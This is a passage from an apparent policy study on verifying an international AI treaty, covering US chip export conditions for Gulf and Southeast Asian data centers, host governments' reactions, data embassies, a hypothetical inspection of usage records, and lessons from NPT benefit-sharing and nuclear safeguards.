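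Export licenses have a serious weakness as a form of verification because the supplier can waive the conditions at any time, for reasons unrelated to compliance. The UAE's licensing conditions were removed after about eight months, with no prior public finding about its conduct. No single government can release another from IAEA safeguards in this way.

An older Emirati arrangement relies on a contract. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the two companies signed an agreement, negotiated with input from both governments, to follow American export law and prevent diversion of the technology. A joint committee is supposed to review compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, outside the Emirati courts. This avoids sending foreign officials into the data center, but it covers only the systems that Microsoft operates. Because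 the text is secret, a third country could not rely on it as evidence.

### How the Saudi deals differ

Saudi Arabia's two main deals divide control differently. The table, based on Chavez, shows the position in October 2025, before the first large licenses.

| Deal | Owner of the site | Who runs the computers | American oversight beyond ordinary export rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft runs its cloud, G42 runs the building | A contract between the companies |
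| Abu Dhabi campus, UAE | G42 | American firms (expected) | A framework between the two governments |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud, Humain its own language models | None announced |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain (expected) | Humain (expected) | None announced |

In the Amazon project, the operator is American, so the US government can question it under American law without any agreement with the Saudi government. In the Nvidia project, by contrast, Nvidia planned to supply a first 18,000 chips for data centers that Humain would run itself and that Saudi officials call a sovereign asset. The Saudi government could open those data centers to an inspector without asking a foreign company, much as Brazil could at Resende.

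But the United States also sees least of what happens in a data center that the host runs, so it has the most reason to demand inspection rights there. Chavez expected the Saudi licenses to include them. The July 2026 rule freed the UAE but not Saudi Arabia, so the two neighbors now have different duties even though they got approval for the same chips in the same month. Just Security doubts this can last, since the Saudis will want the same treatment.

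### Drone strikes on Gulf data centers

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Brookings reports structural damage, power cuts, and further damage from the water used to put out the fires. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had chosen the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Amazon's servers in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline in July, when missiles hit the Bahraini sites again. The Revolutionary Guards also released a video threatening the campus in Abu Dhabi.

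Amazon lost equipment, but the host states have to put out the fires, defend the airspace and live with the risk of another attack. Brookings points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data center's physical safety. A supplier's security promises, in turn, usually concern stolen chips and models, not the safety of people living nearby.

A host therefore has its own reasons for wanting to know what a foreign company is running. Under the law of war, a data center that makes an effective contribution to military action can become a lawful target, while one that serves only banks and hospitals is protected. A government cannot judge this risk if only the operator knows what the chips are used for. Some host states might welcome international inspectors to find out, though no Gulf government appears to have asked for this.

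The attacks may also have weakened the hosts' bargaining position, because a host that has to compete harder for investors will be less able to refuse their conditions. Just Security calculates that a six-month delay, 10 percent higher construction costs and a modest insurance premium would make a data center in the UAE less profitable than one in the United States.

### The American chip rule of November 2026

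Southeast Asia faces less risk from drones, and its data centers have grown quickly. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021. In November 2026 the region's problem was Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that American officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese firms. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, released a new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) contains two main restrictions:

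- Exporters need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. Shipments to companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.
- Suppliers need a license for chips going to any data center in the world that provides large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

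The second restriction resembles the compute threshold of an AI treaty. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them.

BIS also anticipated some ways around the restriction. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold covers the combined compute of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the work over several sites. The restriction also applies if the chips' use changes after the sale, even if their current holder wasn't involved in the original purchase. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license. Because the restriction applies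 everywhere, it also restores one of the limits that stopped applying to the UAE in July.

These export rules contain most of the parts of a verification system, including know-your-customer requirements for operators, a threshold, regular reporting, and consequences for violations. But they depend on who uses the chips, not on how dangerous the work is. An American company could train a hazardous model in Malaysia without breaking the rules, while if a Chinese hospital group rented enough chips there to analyze X-rays, its supplier would need a license.

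The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into three tiers for buying chips. In May 2025 BIS had objected that this would damage relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by the research company Kharon. Eighteen months later BIS gave five countries a separate, lower status and warned that it might downgrade others that tolerate evasion. The US government evidently understood the complaint about unequal status when it criticized a previous administration's rule.

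### What Southeast Asian governments said

None of the four Southeast Asian governments refused to cooperate. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that Thailand's vice minister for commerce said her country was prepared for the rule and did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China. Indonesia was reviewing the rule and asking companies about its effects. Indonesian officials had already raided Megaspeed's local subsidiary, in an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks with chips missing.

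Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, wanted legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. On 18 November CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026) reported that the two governments would discuss how to arrange this access. But Singapore also complained about reciprocity. According to Ng's *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (2026), its home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help Singapore's own investigations despite repeated requests. The main example was a case involving Super Micro, an American server maker.

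Malaysia's reaction was more mixed. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data center operators to comply with the US chip rules and promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the requirements (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). He also said that Malaysia had received no evidence of illegal re-exports by data center tenants. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, and asked for shipping documents before taking action.

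Malaysia had started looking for its own solution before the rule came out. On 12 November Johari said the government was considering a law that would let it monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a law would be useful to an international inspectorate, which could check Malaysia's records much as the IAEA checks national accounts of nuclear material. But Malaysia had an urgent commercial reason to act. Bankers said about half of the financing deals for planned data centers had stalled, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026).

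Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to keep Chinese or other foreign companies from investing and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times, *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*, 2026). He described the American condition as a limit on where US companies may export the chips they make in Malaysia. The BIS rule mainly concerns chips going into the country, so he may have been talking about other terms under negotiation. Either way, his principle was that a foreign government may direct its own companies in Malaysia but not other companies there.

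The exemption for American companies raises a more ordinary concern about discrimination. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned that the exemption could give American cloud firms an advantage in Thailand. If two data centers in Bangkok ordered the same chips, shipments to the American-owned one would require monthly reports, while shipments to the Thai-owned one would require a license that BIS could refuse.

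These reactions are better evidence than speeches at AI summits, because the governments were responding to a real demand about data centers in their countries. They wanted clear rules, proof before punishment, help in return and freedom to deal with China, but their statements didn't reject foreign oversight in general. However, the rule puts duties on companies and doesn't require any of these governments to admit a permanent foreign inspectorate. The governments also depend on American chips, which gives them a reason to soften their objections.

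### Negotiated and imposed conditions

The Gulf and Southeast Asian conditions look alike on paper, but the hosts had very different opportunities to influence them:

| Condition | How it came about | The host's options |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and reserved compute in Abu Dhabi | The two governments agreed on them in May 2025 | Bargain before signing |
| Security and reporting terms in the November 2025 licenses | The United States set them after long talks | Decline the chips |
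| Licenses for chips going to five countries | The United States decided alone | Comment on the rule, or ask for an exemption |
| Licenses for serving Chinese companies | The United States decided alone, and included chips already in use | Comment, press for changes, or leave operators to comply or risk their future supply |

The division is imperfect. Singapore is trying to negotiate better terms after the fact, and the UAE was in a weaker position than the word "agreed" suggests, because it already needed American permission for every shipment.

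Defenders of such conditions see them as terms of a voluntary purchase. They argue that nobody is entitled to another country's most advanced technology, and that a seller may reasonably ask where it will end up. The buyers also seem to think the chips are worth the conditions. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year and Humain spoke of 600,000 over three years, far more than the United States approved, although both knew that conditions would apply.

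Critics can answer that this inspection is not reciprocal, because the United States learns who is renting computers in Malaysia without giving Malaysia any information about data centers in Virginia. The U.S. government also writes the rule, investigates violations and decides on the penalty. Malaysia consented, but without much freedom, because there are few other places to buy comparable chips. Anwar defended his concessions by telling parliament that "we have no other choice if we want to advance" the country's semiconductor and electronics industries.

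The purchase argument works well for a license that a company accepts before its chips arrive, but badly for chips already in place. A Thai company that bought its chips in 2025 cannot have agreed to a condition that BIS wrote in November 2026. A defender might reply that American rules have long covered later transfers and that buyers knew the rules could change, but even Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on compliance, calls some of BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. The possible penalties for countries are even harder to describe as terms of sale, because they include import restrictions that could hurt businesses that have never bought an AI chip, such as a Malaysian furniture maker.

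### Military bases and data embassies

States have shared authority over a single site before. On a foreign military base, the host keeps its sovereignty but consents by treaty to another state's daily control. Under NATO's 1951 agreement on visiting forces, if the visiting force alone is responsible for damaging someone's property in the course of its duties, its government normally pays 75 percent of the compensation and the host pays 25 percent. No equally clear terms are public for the Gulf data centers.

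Host states can also change their minds. The Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty on American bases in 1991, and the last American forces left the following year. Brookings warns that hosts could gain similar leverage over AI, because a company that has trained its models abroad for years could not quickly move the work home.

Military bases also offer a precedent for inspections by a third party. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles covered American missiles at, or meant for, bases in Belgium, Italy, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and West Germany. Soviet inspectors had to enter those countries, so the United States concluded a separate agreement with the five hosts. Inspecting American-run data centers abroad would probably require a similar agreement, with the host state and the United States both consenting in advance.

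With a data embassy, it is the foreign state that needs protection from its host. Estonia wanted copies of its most important government records outside its borders in case of an invasion or a major cyberattack. Under a 2017 treaty, it keeps servers in a data center in Luxembourg, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the protected area without Estonian permission. The two governments wrote the treaty because the law on ordinary embassies did not clearly cover servers in a data center.

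Some Gulf states have tried to offer this kind of protection more widely. A 2018 Bahraini law lets foreign customers keep data in the country under their own state's law, and a draft law Saudi Arabia published in 2025 would let foreign governments set up data embassies there. Such laws restrain the host's officials, but they do not prevent physical attacks like the drone strikes on Bahrain.

Estonia's backup records need little computing power, so they would give AI inspectors little reason for concern. But a government that rented 5,000 AI chips under the same protection would have 3.6 million chip-hours over 30 days (5,000 × 24 × 30), well above the 2 million needed for the forbidden training run in the earlier examples. An AI treaty could address this by protecting the data in a data embassy while still allowing inspectors to measure the total amount of computing.

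### An inspector asks for usage records

Suppose state B has joined an AI treaty with its own inspectorate. B's leading technology company has built a data center with 20,000 chips in B. An American firm runs it, and the health ministry of a third country, C, uses it to store patient records and analyze scans. An inspector suspects a forbidden training run and asks for records of how many chips each customer used over the past 30 days.

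B must consent to the inspection because the building is on its territory. It gave that consent when it joined the treaty, provided that the treaty covers privately owned and foreign-operated sites. B also needs a law requiring companies to comply, or the owner could turn the inspector away and leave B in breach. With such a law, the owner's permission is not needed.

The American firm has no legal right to veto an inspection that B's law requires, but it keeps the logs. B can order the firm's local branch to produce them. If the logs are on servers in the United States, the order may achieve nothing without the US government's help. Inspectors need C's permission to enter the building only if B has granted C a data embassy.

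B's own privacy law might forbid disclosure, but B can change it, and a state may not use its domestic law as an excuse for breaking a treaty. US export rules could also be an obstacle, because showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export. The firm might therefore need a license before explaining its systems to an inspector from a third country. Disclosing simple usage totals would be much less likely to require one.

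C's law protects the patients, and if C belongs to the European Union, its data protection law may continue to apply to their records stored in B. Under EU law, a foreign authority's order alone is not a sufficient reason to hand over personal data. An international agreement can supply the legal basis only if it is in force between the relevant parties. If C never joined the AI treaty, the American firm could face an order from B to disclose the records and a duty under C's law not to.

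Often the inspector can avoid the conflict by asking for less. The operator could replace customers' names with code numbers and report only chip-hours. The data center provides 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days (20,000 chips × 24 hours × 30 days). If C's health ministry, listed only by its code number, used 300,000, that is too few for the suspected run, and the inspector doesn't need to know who the customer is or see any scans. A customer that used 6 million would have to answer more questions.

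*Who answers for a breach?* That depends on what went wrong:

| Event | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| The owner refuses entry | B answers to the other members, and can punish the owner under its own law |
| The American firm withholds the logs on orders from Washington | B has still failed to deliver them. The United States answers too, but only if it has joined |
| The American firm itself carried out the forbidden run | The firm, under B's law and perhaps American law. B answers if it failed in its duty to prevent or report the run |
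| An inspector leaks C's patient records | The inspectorate, though it would probably be immune from lawsuits in national courts |

In the second case, B is blamed for a decision another government made. In the last, the patients would depend on whatever claims procedure the treaty provided, and C, as a non-member, might have no standing to use it.

The NPT offers a partial remedy. Under it, a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all civilian nuclear work on its own soil, and also on any such work abroad that it controls or has legal authority over. An AI treaty with similar wording could make both B and the United States responsible for the same data center, but only if the United States joins. Until then, B would be promising records that a foreign company holds and a foreign government could tell it to withhold. A cautious host might therefore wait for the operator's home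 state to sign first, or require the operator, as a condition of its permit, to keep a readable copy of the logs inside the country.

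## Sharing benefits in exchange for accepting inspections

The governments that buy American chips already accept some foreign oversight to get them. A treaty could make this exchange explicit by giving technology, access, money or training to states that admit inspectors. Researchers call this benefit-sharing. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) contains the best-known bargain of this kind, and its parties still disagree about whether the suppliers have kept their commitments.

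### What Article IV promises

Article IV gives every party a right to peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", as long as it keeps its promises about weapons. All parties must facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Those "in a position to do so" must help others develop peaceful uses, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas.

Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty firmly establishes a right to peaceful nuclear energy, but its promise of help is vague. It specifies no technology, quantity, price or date, so each supplier can judge for itself what is possible. A state that cannot buy a reactor would therefore struggle to prove that anyone had broken the treaty. But if a state turns an inspector away from a declared plant, the inspector can point to a specific clause of that state's safeguards agreement.

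### The IAEA's aid program

The IAEA's technical cooperation program is the main channel for nuclear aid. Governments propose projects, and the agency supplies experts, training and equipment, mostly for uses such as cancer treatment, farming and water management. For 2025 the IAEA planned to spend €128.1 million on the program, or 17 percent of the agency's total resources. The program helps roughly 150 countries and territories, so the average is about €850,000 each, compared with the several billion that a large power reactor costs.

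The IAEA's funding for aid is also less dependable than its funding for inspections. Members must pay an assessed share of the regular budget, which covers most inspection work. Payments to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary, although the agency sets a target and suggests a share for each member. In 2024 the target was €96 million. According to the IAEA, 111 of its 177 members paid in full, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. That count probably exaggerates the missing money, since many of the states that paid nothing are likely to be poor ones with very small shares. The IAEA's accounts show that voluntary contributions for all purposes fell by 11.4 percent in 2024, while revenue from assessed contributions rose by 2 percent.

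Evidence on the program's results is limited. The non-aligned parties to the NPT praise its work on health, agriculture and water, and mainly want its funding to be "sufficient, assured and predictable". The EU, which speaks for many donors, asks for systematic evaluation of whether projects are effective and lasting. Neither position is evidence of what recipients would have had without the aid.

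The IAEA's aid program has probably done more for medicine and farming than for energy. Only about thirty countries operate nuclear power plants, and they mostly built or bought them with little help from the program. High costs and small electricity grids explain much of why the number is so low, so it is weak evidence of a broken promise. Pakistan also receives the aid, though it belongs to the IAEA but not the NPT, so the aid is not a reward for accepting the treaty's inspections.

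### Export controls and the right to technology

The Non-Aligned Movement's complaint concerns trade more than aid. In *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2013), the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT cited Article IV of the treaty as its basis for objecting to the Additional Protocol as a condition of sale. It also rejected the idea that some peaceful technology is too "sensitive" to share.

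The group also objects that some nuclear-weapon states supply countries outside the treaty. In 2008, for example, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the usual requirement of safeguards on all nuclear facilities, although India had kept its weapons. A state that had given up nuclear weapons decades earlier could fairly ask what it had gained by joining the treaty.

Suppliers rely on another part of the NPT, Article III, paragraph 2, which forbids exports of nuclear material and specialized equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states unless safeguards apply. The Zangger Committee, a group of exporting states that lists the equipment this covers, told the 2026 review conference that the paragraph is vital to keeping exports peaceful. The paragraph justifies requiring the safeguards in the treaty, but not additional ones.

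Suppliers need a second argument, that the technology itself brings a country closer to a bomb. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Enrichment is even harder to separate from weapons. By the standard measure of effort, enriching uranium to 5 percent, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, takes about two-thirds of the work needed to reach 90 percent. Reaching 20 percent takes about nine-tenths. A fully inspected plant can therefore shorten the route to a weapon if the government later expels the inspectors.

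The suppliers are right about the physics of enrichment, and the Non-Aligned Movement is right that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the Additional Protocol voluntary. Article IV of the treaty doesn't oblige any particular country to sell centrifuges. But when suppliers make the protocol a condition of sale, they decide which countries must accept it and can exempt others.

### The US-Saudi nuclear agreement

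The United States and Saudi Arabia signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes a decades-long partnership worth billions of dollars. The Arms Control Association (2026) lists nine nonproliferation conditions that American law attaches to such agreements. They include permanent safeguards on what the United States supplies and American consent before anyone enriches it. The United States may also demand its goods back if the buyer tests a nuclear device or violates its safeguards agreement.

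Earlier American governments had also wanted Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol and renounce enrichment. Saudi Arabia refused, although the United Arab Emirates had renounced enrichment and reprocessing in its own 2009 agreement (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Trump administration dropped both demands and, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), waived a law that restricts such agreements with states that lack certain safeguards. The two governments instead wrote a bilateral safeguards agreement, which the IAEA would carry out if its Board approves.

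| | Additional Protocol | US-Saudi safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | The whole country | Sites used for cooperation with the United States |
| Notice of a visit | Usually 24 hours, or 2 if inspectors are already there | The same |
| Ten-year nuclear plans | Required | Required |
| Uranium mines and mills | Included | Apparently excluded if Saudi Arabia runs them alone |
| Places the state never declared | Inspectors can ask for access | The two governments consult the IAEA |
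| Environmental samples | At specific places, and over wide areas if the Board approves | At specific places only |

The agreement also opens a path to enrichment. After a two-year joint study, the two governments could agree on a plant that enriches uranium to at most 5 percent, or 20 percent after another study. The United States might build and run the plant as a "black box", so that Saudi staff would not learn how the centrifuges work. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state (Arms Control Association, *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*, 2026).

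Experts disagree about the result. The Arms Control Association wants the Senate to reject the agreement, mainly because inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites. Nephew (2026), in *The Real U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is Better Than We Thought*, finds the text better than press reports had suggested. The agreement forbids the transfer of secret design data, and its requirement for American consent amounts to a veto over Saudi nuclear projects. These assessments are compatible because the United States would control what it supplies quite tightly, while the IAEA would learn less than it should about anything Saudi Arabia did alone or with another supplier.

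Saudi Arabia thus obtained nuclear trade without an Additional Protocol, which NAM has long demanded, but as a concession to one wealthy buyer. Such concessions could make inspection terms depend on a buyer's wealth as well as on risk. The Emirates accepted much stricter terms, but their 2009 agreement lets them ask for consultations if another state in the region gets better ones, so the Saudi deal may loosen theirs too.

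Even after the signing, it was unclear what Saudi Arabia would have to give in return. The day after announcing the deal, President Trump said it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognized Israel. The agreement contains no such condition. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) forecast that the agreement would enter into force in December. On 1 December, two senators predicted a vote within days on their attempt to block it (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*).

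### What an AI agreement could share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the benefits that could be shared into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. A treaty needs a finer division, because the items in each group differ in how easily a supplier can take them back and how much danger they add. The ratings below are rough judgments.

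| Benefit | What the recipient gains | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Does it add to the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of a model on the developer's servers | Immediate use, with no data center | Yes, within minutes | Somewhat, through misuse, but the developer can monitor it |
| A copy of a model's weights | Independent use and adaptation | No | Yes, if the model has dangerous abilities |
| Computing time in the cloud | Freedom to train and run its own models | Yes, at any time | Somewhat, but usage is visible to the supplier |
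| Chips | Physical control and local industry | Only future deliveries and support, unless the chips have a remote lock | Yes, especially in large groups |
| Money | Freedom to choose | Only future payments | Little directly, though money can buy chips |
| Training for people | Lasting skills | No | Usually little |
| A voice in research | Influence over priorities and evidence | Partly, by ignoring or leaving the project | Little, unless the work reveals how to build stronger models |

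Using a model on the developer's servers resembles buying from the black-box enrichment plant, since the customer gets the product without learning how to make it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would develop or acquire advanced systems and distribute them. Governments could earn membership by accepting stricter regulation or limits on military AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) discusses a joint project, sometimes called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory. The project could license local organizations to offer its model in their own countries, which would give recipients more control than an account with a foreign company.

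Sharing a copy of a model's weights gives the recipient the most protection against losing access. It also carries the most risk if the model can help someone build a weapon, because nobody can recall the copy once the danger is discovered. Sharing chips carries a similar but smaller risk. *Democratising AI* (2023) therefore recommends weighing the benefits of wider access to compute against the chance of misuse.

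One compromise is to share computing time. Dennis and colleagues suggest a shared pool, or subsidies that let developers in poorer countries rent cloud services. Suppliers can adjust or withdraw this access, which helps them enforce a treaty but worries anyone who depends on the access. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends that development banks help pay for access and that independent reviewers check who qualifies. It also calls for portable workloads, so that users could move their work to another provider. This would be a useful protection if another provider were willing to take them.

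The largest public proposal is a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in February 2026. The South Centre, a policy organization of developing countries, says the fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. A 2025 UN report describes the aim as a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country. The fund would rely on voluntary financing, as the IAEA's aid does. By comparison, in 2024 an American partnership with developing countries pledged $100 million for AI training and access.

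A $3 billion fund would pay for little AI development at the frontier. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* puts the cost of training one large language model at $300 million to $400 million, so the whole fund would cover seven to ten. If 130 developing countries shared it equally, each would get about $23 million. A country that spent half its share on chips could buy roughly 370 H100s at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each.

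The cluster would greatly help universities and hospitals, but it would be far above the 16-chip limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A training run of about a month could also break the draft's ban on runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Under a treaty that strict, sharing chips would spread inspections to countries that previously had nothing to inspect.

Training people avoids most of these problems. Podar, Baffour and colleagues propose in *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide* that richer countries help establish AI safety institutes in the global South through fellowships and partnerships. Some of those trainees could become inspectors, or learn to examine foreign-made monitoring equipment for hidden functions. A compute-poor state would then have less reason to fear being spied on as Iraq was. But trainees may emigrate. Dennis and colleagues cite an estimate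 that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

Giving states a voice in research is a small concession that addresses a common complaint from developing countries. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the forty members of an international scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The panel assesses existing evidence and has no power over what companies build. Joint laboratory work would give participants more influence but requires more caution. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that even safety research can advance AI capabilities or expose sensitive information.

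None of the UN plans offers benefits in exchange for accepting inspections. The Global Fund would accompany a national AI strategy and some international collaboration, which is far less than admitting inspectors. Researchers have proposed the exchange more directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes benefit-sharing as a way to attract states not at the forefront of AI.

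### How well benefits answer the objections

Compensation works best when the objection is that inspections burden countries unequally. If a small country has to spend money and staff time on inspections and give up some commercial secrecy, others can cover its expenses and staff time and offer something in return for the lost secrecy. The compensation doesn't have to match the burden exactly, because a government only has to prefer inspections with compensation to staying out.

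The benefits offered in exchange for inspections must include something the country could not get anyway. ChatGPT and its main rivals were already available in most countries in early 2025, so promising ordinary access would persuade few governments to accept inspections. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37 percent of people were online in 2023, and many people there might benefit more from electricity and internet cables than from a stronger model. A wealthy Gulf state can pay for its own infrastructure and may care more about permission to buy chips.

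Suppliers could make membership more attractive by withholding chips or trade from non-members. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a proposal under which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would strengthen the incentive to join, but by penalizing states that stay out instead of rewarding those that join. Exceptions for some non-members would weaken that incentive, and NAM's complaint about India shows that members object when an outsider gets the benefits without the obligations.

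Benefits do much less to address unequal status. A state could receive free computing time and still have no vote on the compute threshold. During the NPT negotiations, India's delegate rejected compensation for unequal status. Some governments might still accept the benefits and tolerate the inequality, as many NPT members have, which would make the treaty workable but not fair.

Sharing finished models could even strengthen the charge that a treaty entrenches the leaders in AI, because more countries would rely on a few companies. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) stress in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that companies and governments develop and govern AI within existing imbalances of power. Skills and research funding would do more to reduce that reliance, but they would also help a country build its own frontier AI, which the treaty might forbid.

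Benefits can worsen the sovereignty problem. Suppose a government accepts inspectors in return for a model that soon runs its tax offices and hospital bookings. The supplier may be able to see some of what officials ask the model, and could later demand support on an unrelated issue. The government could still leave the treaty, but it would lose services that its citizens use every day. Dennis and colleagues warn that suppliers could use benefits for coercion, and that a country which had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if the supplier broke its promise.

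Defenders of benefit-sharing can rightly reply that a bargain is meant to create mutual dependence, and that a treaty gives little protection if nobody minds leaving it. But here the dependence is mostly on one side. If a compute-poor state expelled inspectors, the frontier state would lose some information, while the compute-poor state might lose its hospital software.

States may also compete less if benefits are shared, but this is disputed. A country that expects a share of the winner's gains has less reason to race. But Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap and encourages a lagging state to enter a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing income or medical applications seems less likely to have that effect than sharing chips or training methods.

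### Vague promises and delivery schedules

An AI treaty could copy the phrase "fullest possible" from Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, or it could list what suppliers must deliver and when. Frontier states would probably prefer the vaguer phrase, since they cannot know what their technology will be able to do in five years. A recipient should want the list, because it makes a missed delivery easy to prove.

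| | "Fullest possible" cooperation | A binding schedule |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier delivers too little | The recipient must first show that more was possible. It can then complain, refuse new duties or leave | The missed date proves the breach. The recipient can claim whatever remedy the treaty provides |
| The recipient refuses inspectors | The supplier can stop helping, and may say it never owed a particular amount | The supplier can stop the next delivery, if the treaty links deliveries to inspections |

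India's experience with nuclear fuel shows that a schedule for delivering benefits is not enough. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply fuel for India's Tarapur power plant for thirty years. After India's 1974 nuclear test, Congress changed the conditions despite that agreement, passing a law that required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities. India refused, American deliveries ended within a few years, and France took over as supplier.

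The other case is the 1994 Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea. North Korea froze its plutonium program under IAEA monitoring. In return, an American-led consortium was to build it two power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year. The freeze lasted eight years, but construction fell far behind. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment program, and the consortium stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, when they were most needed, and announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003. Each side could point to the other's failure to keep the agreement.

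Letting a state suspend AI inspections whenever a delivery of promised benefits is late would be unwise, because inspections also protect other countries, which may have had nothing to do with the delay. Financial compensation is a better first remedy.

For example, a supplier might owe a small country the use of 500 chips in the cloud. That is 1.08 million chip-hours every 90 days (500 × 24 × 90), worth about $2.2 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Before the treaty took effect, the supplier could deposit a year's value, nearly $9 million, with a bank in a neutral country. If the supplier failed to provide a quarter's computing, the bank would pay the recipient, who could rent computing elsewhere while inspections continued. The treaty would also have to stop the recipient from saving up unused time, since two quarters' worth would be enough for the forbidden run of 2 million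 chip-hours in the earlier examples.

Money does not help a state if every supplier refuses to sell to it. The IAEA partly addresses this problem for nuclear fuel by keeping a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A member state whose supply fails for political reasons can buy from the reserve if its safeguards record is in order. A neutral organization could similarly hold spare computing capacity for treaty members. It would have to replace its chips every few years and keep its data center in a country that no frontier state could easily pressure.

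If the recipient breaks its promises, the supplier has quicker remedies. It can turn off a hosted model at once and stop future shipments of chips, though it cannot take back skills or a copied model. The IAEA's statute provides a more orderly process, in which the Board may suspend assistance and call for the return of materials and equipment when a member violates its safeguards obligations. An AI treaty could likewise require a collective decision and a notice period before anyone cut off a service that hospitals depend on, with an exception for immediate danger.

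## Whether inspection burdens can be symmetrical

Benefit-sharing compensates a state for accepting unequal inspections. The other proposed answer to the discrimination objection is to make the inspections equal, which can mean at least three things:

- The same rule: every state has the same duties.
- The same number: every state receives as many inspections as the others.
- The same burden relative to size: a state with ten times as many chips receives about ten times as much inspection.

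A treaty can satisfy one of these and fail the others. A rule that inspectors visit every large data center once a year applies to all states alike, but a state with fifty such sites gets fifty visits and a state with none gets none. Earlier arms control treaties have tried versions of each.

### What voluntary offers amount to

The five nuclear-weapon states opened some civilian facilities to the IAEA partly to soften the charge that the NPT discriminates. Manufacturers in countries such as West Germany feared that inspections would slow their plants and expose their designs while their American competitors faced none. The United States also meant its offer to show that safeguards brought no economic disadvantage, according to an archived page of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

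Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026) lists the facilities that were under IAEA safeguards, or held safeguarded material, in 2024:

| State | Number | Type of facility |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | A power reactor and an enrichment plant |
| France | 3 | A fuel fabrication plant, a reprocessing plant and an enrichment plant |
| Russia | 1 | A storage facility |
| United Kingdom | 3 | An enrichment plant and two storage facilities |
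| United States | 1 | A storage facility |

The five nuclear-weapon states have ten listed facilities in total. India, which never joined the NPT, had sixteen. The 2018 list for the five was the same except for an additional research reactor in China, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace.

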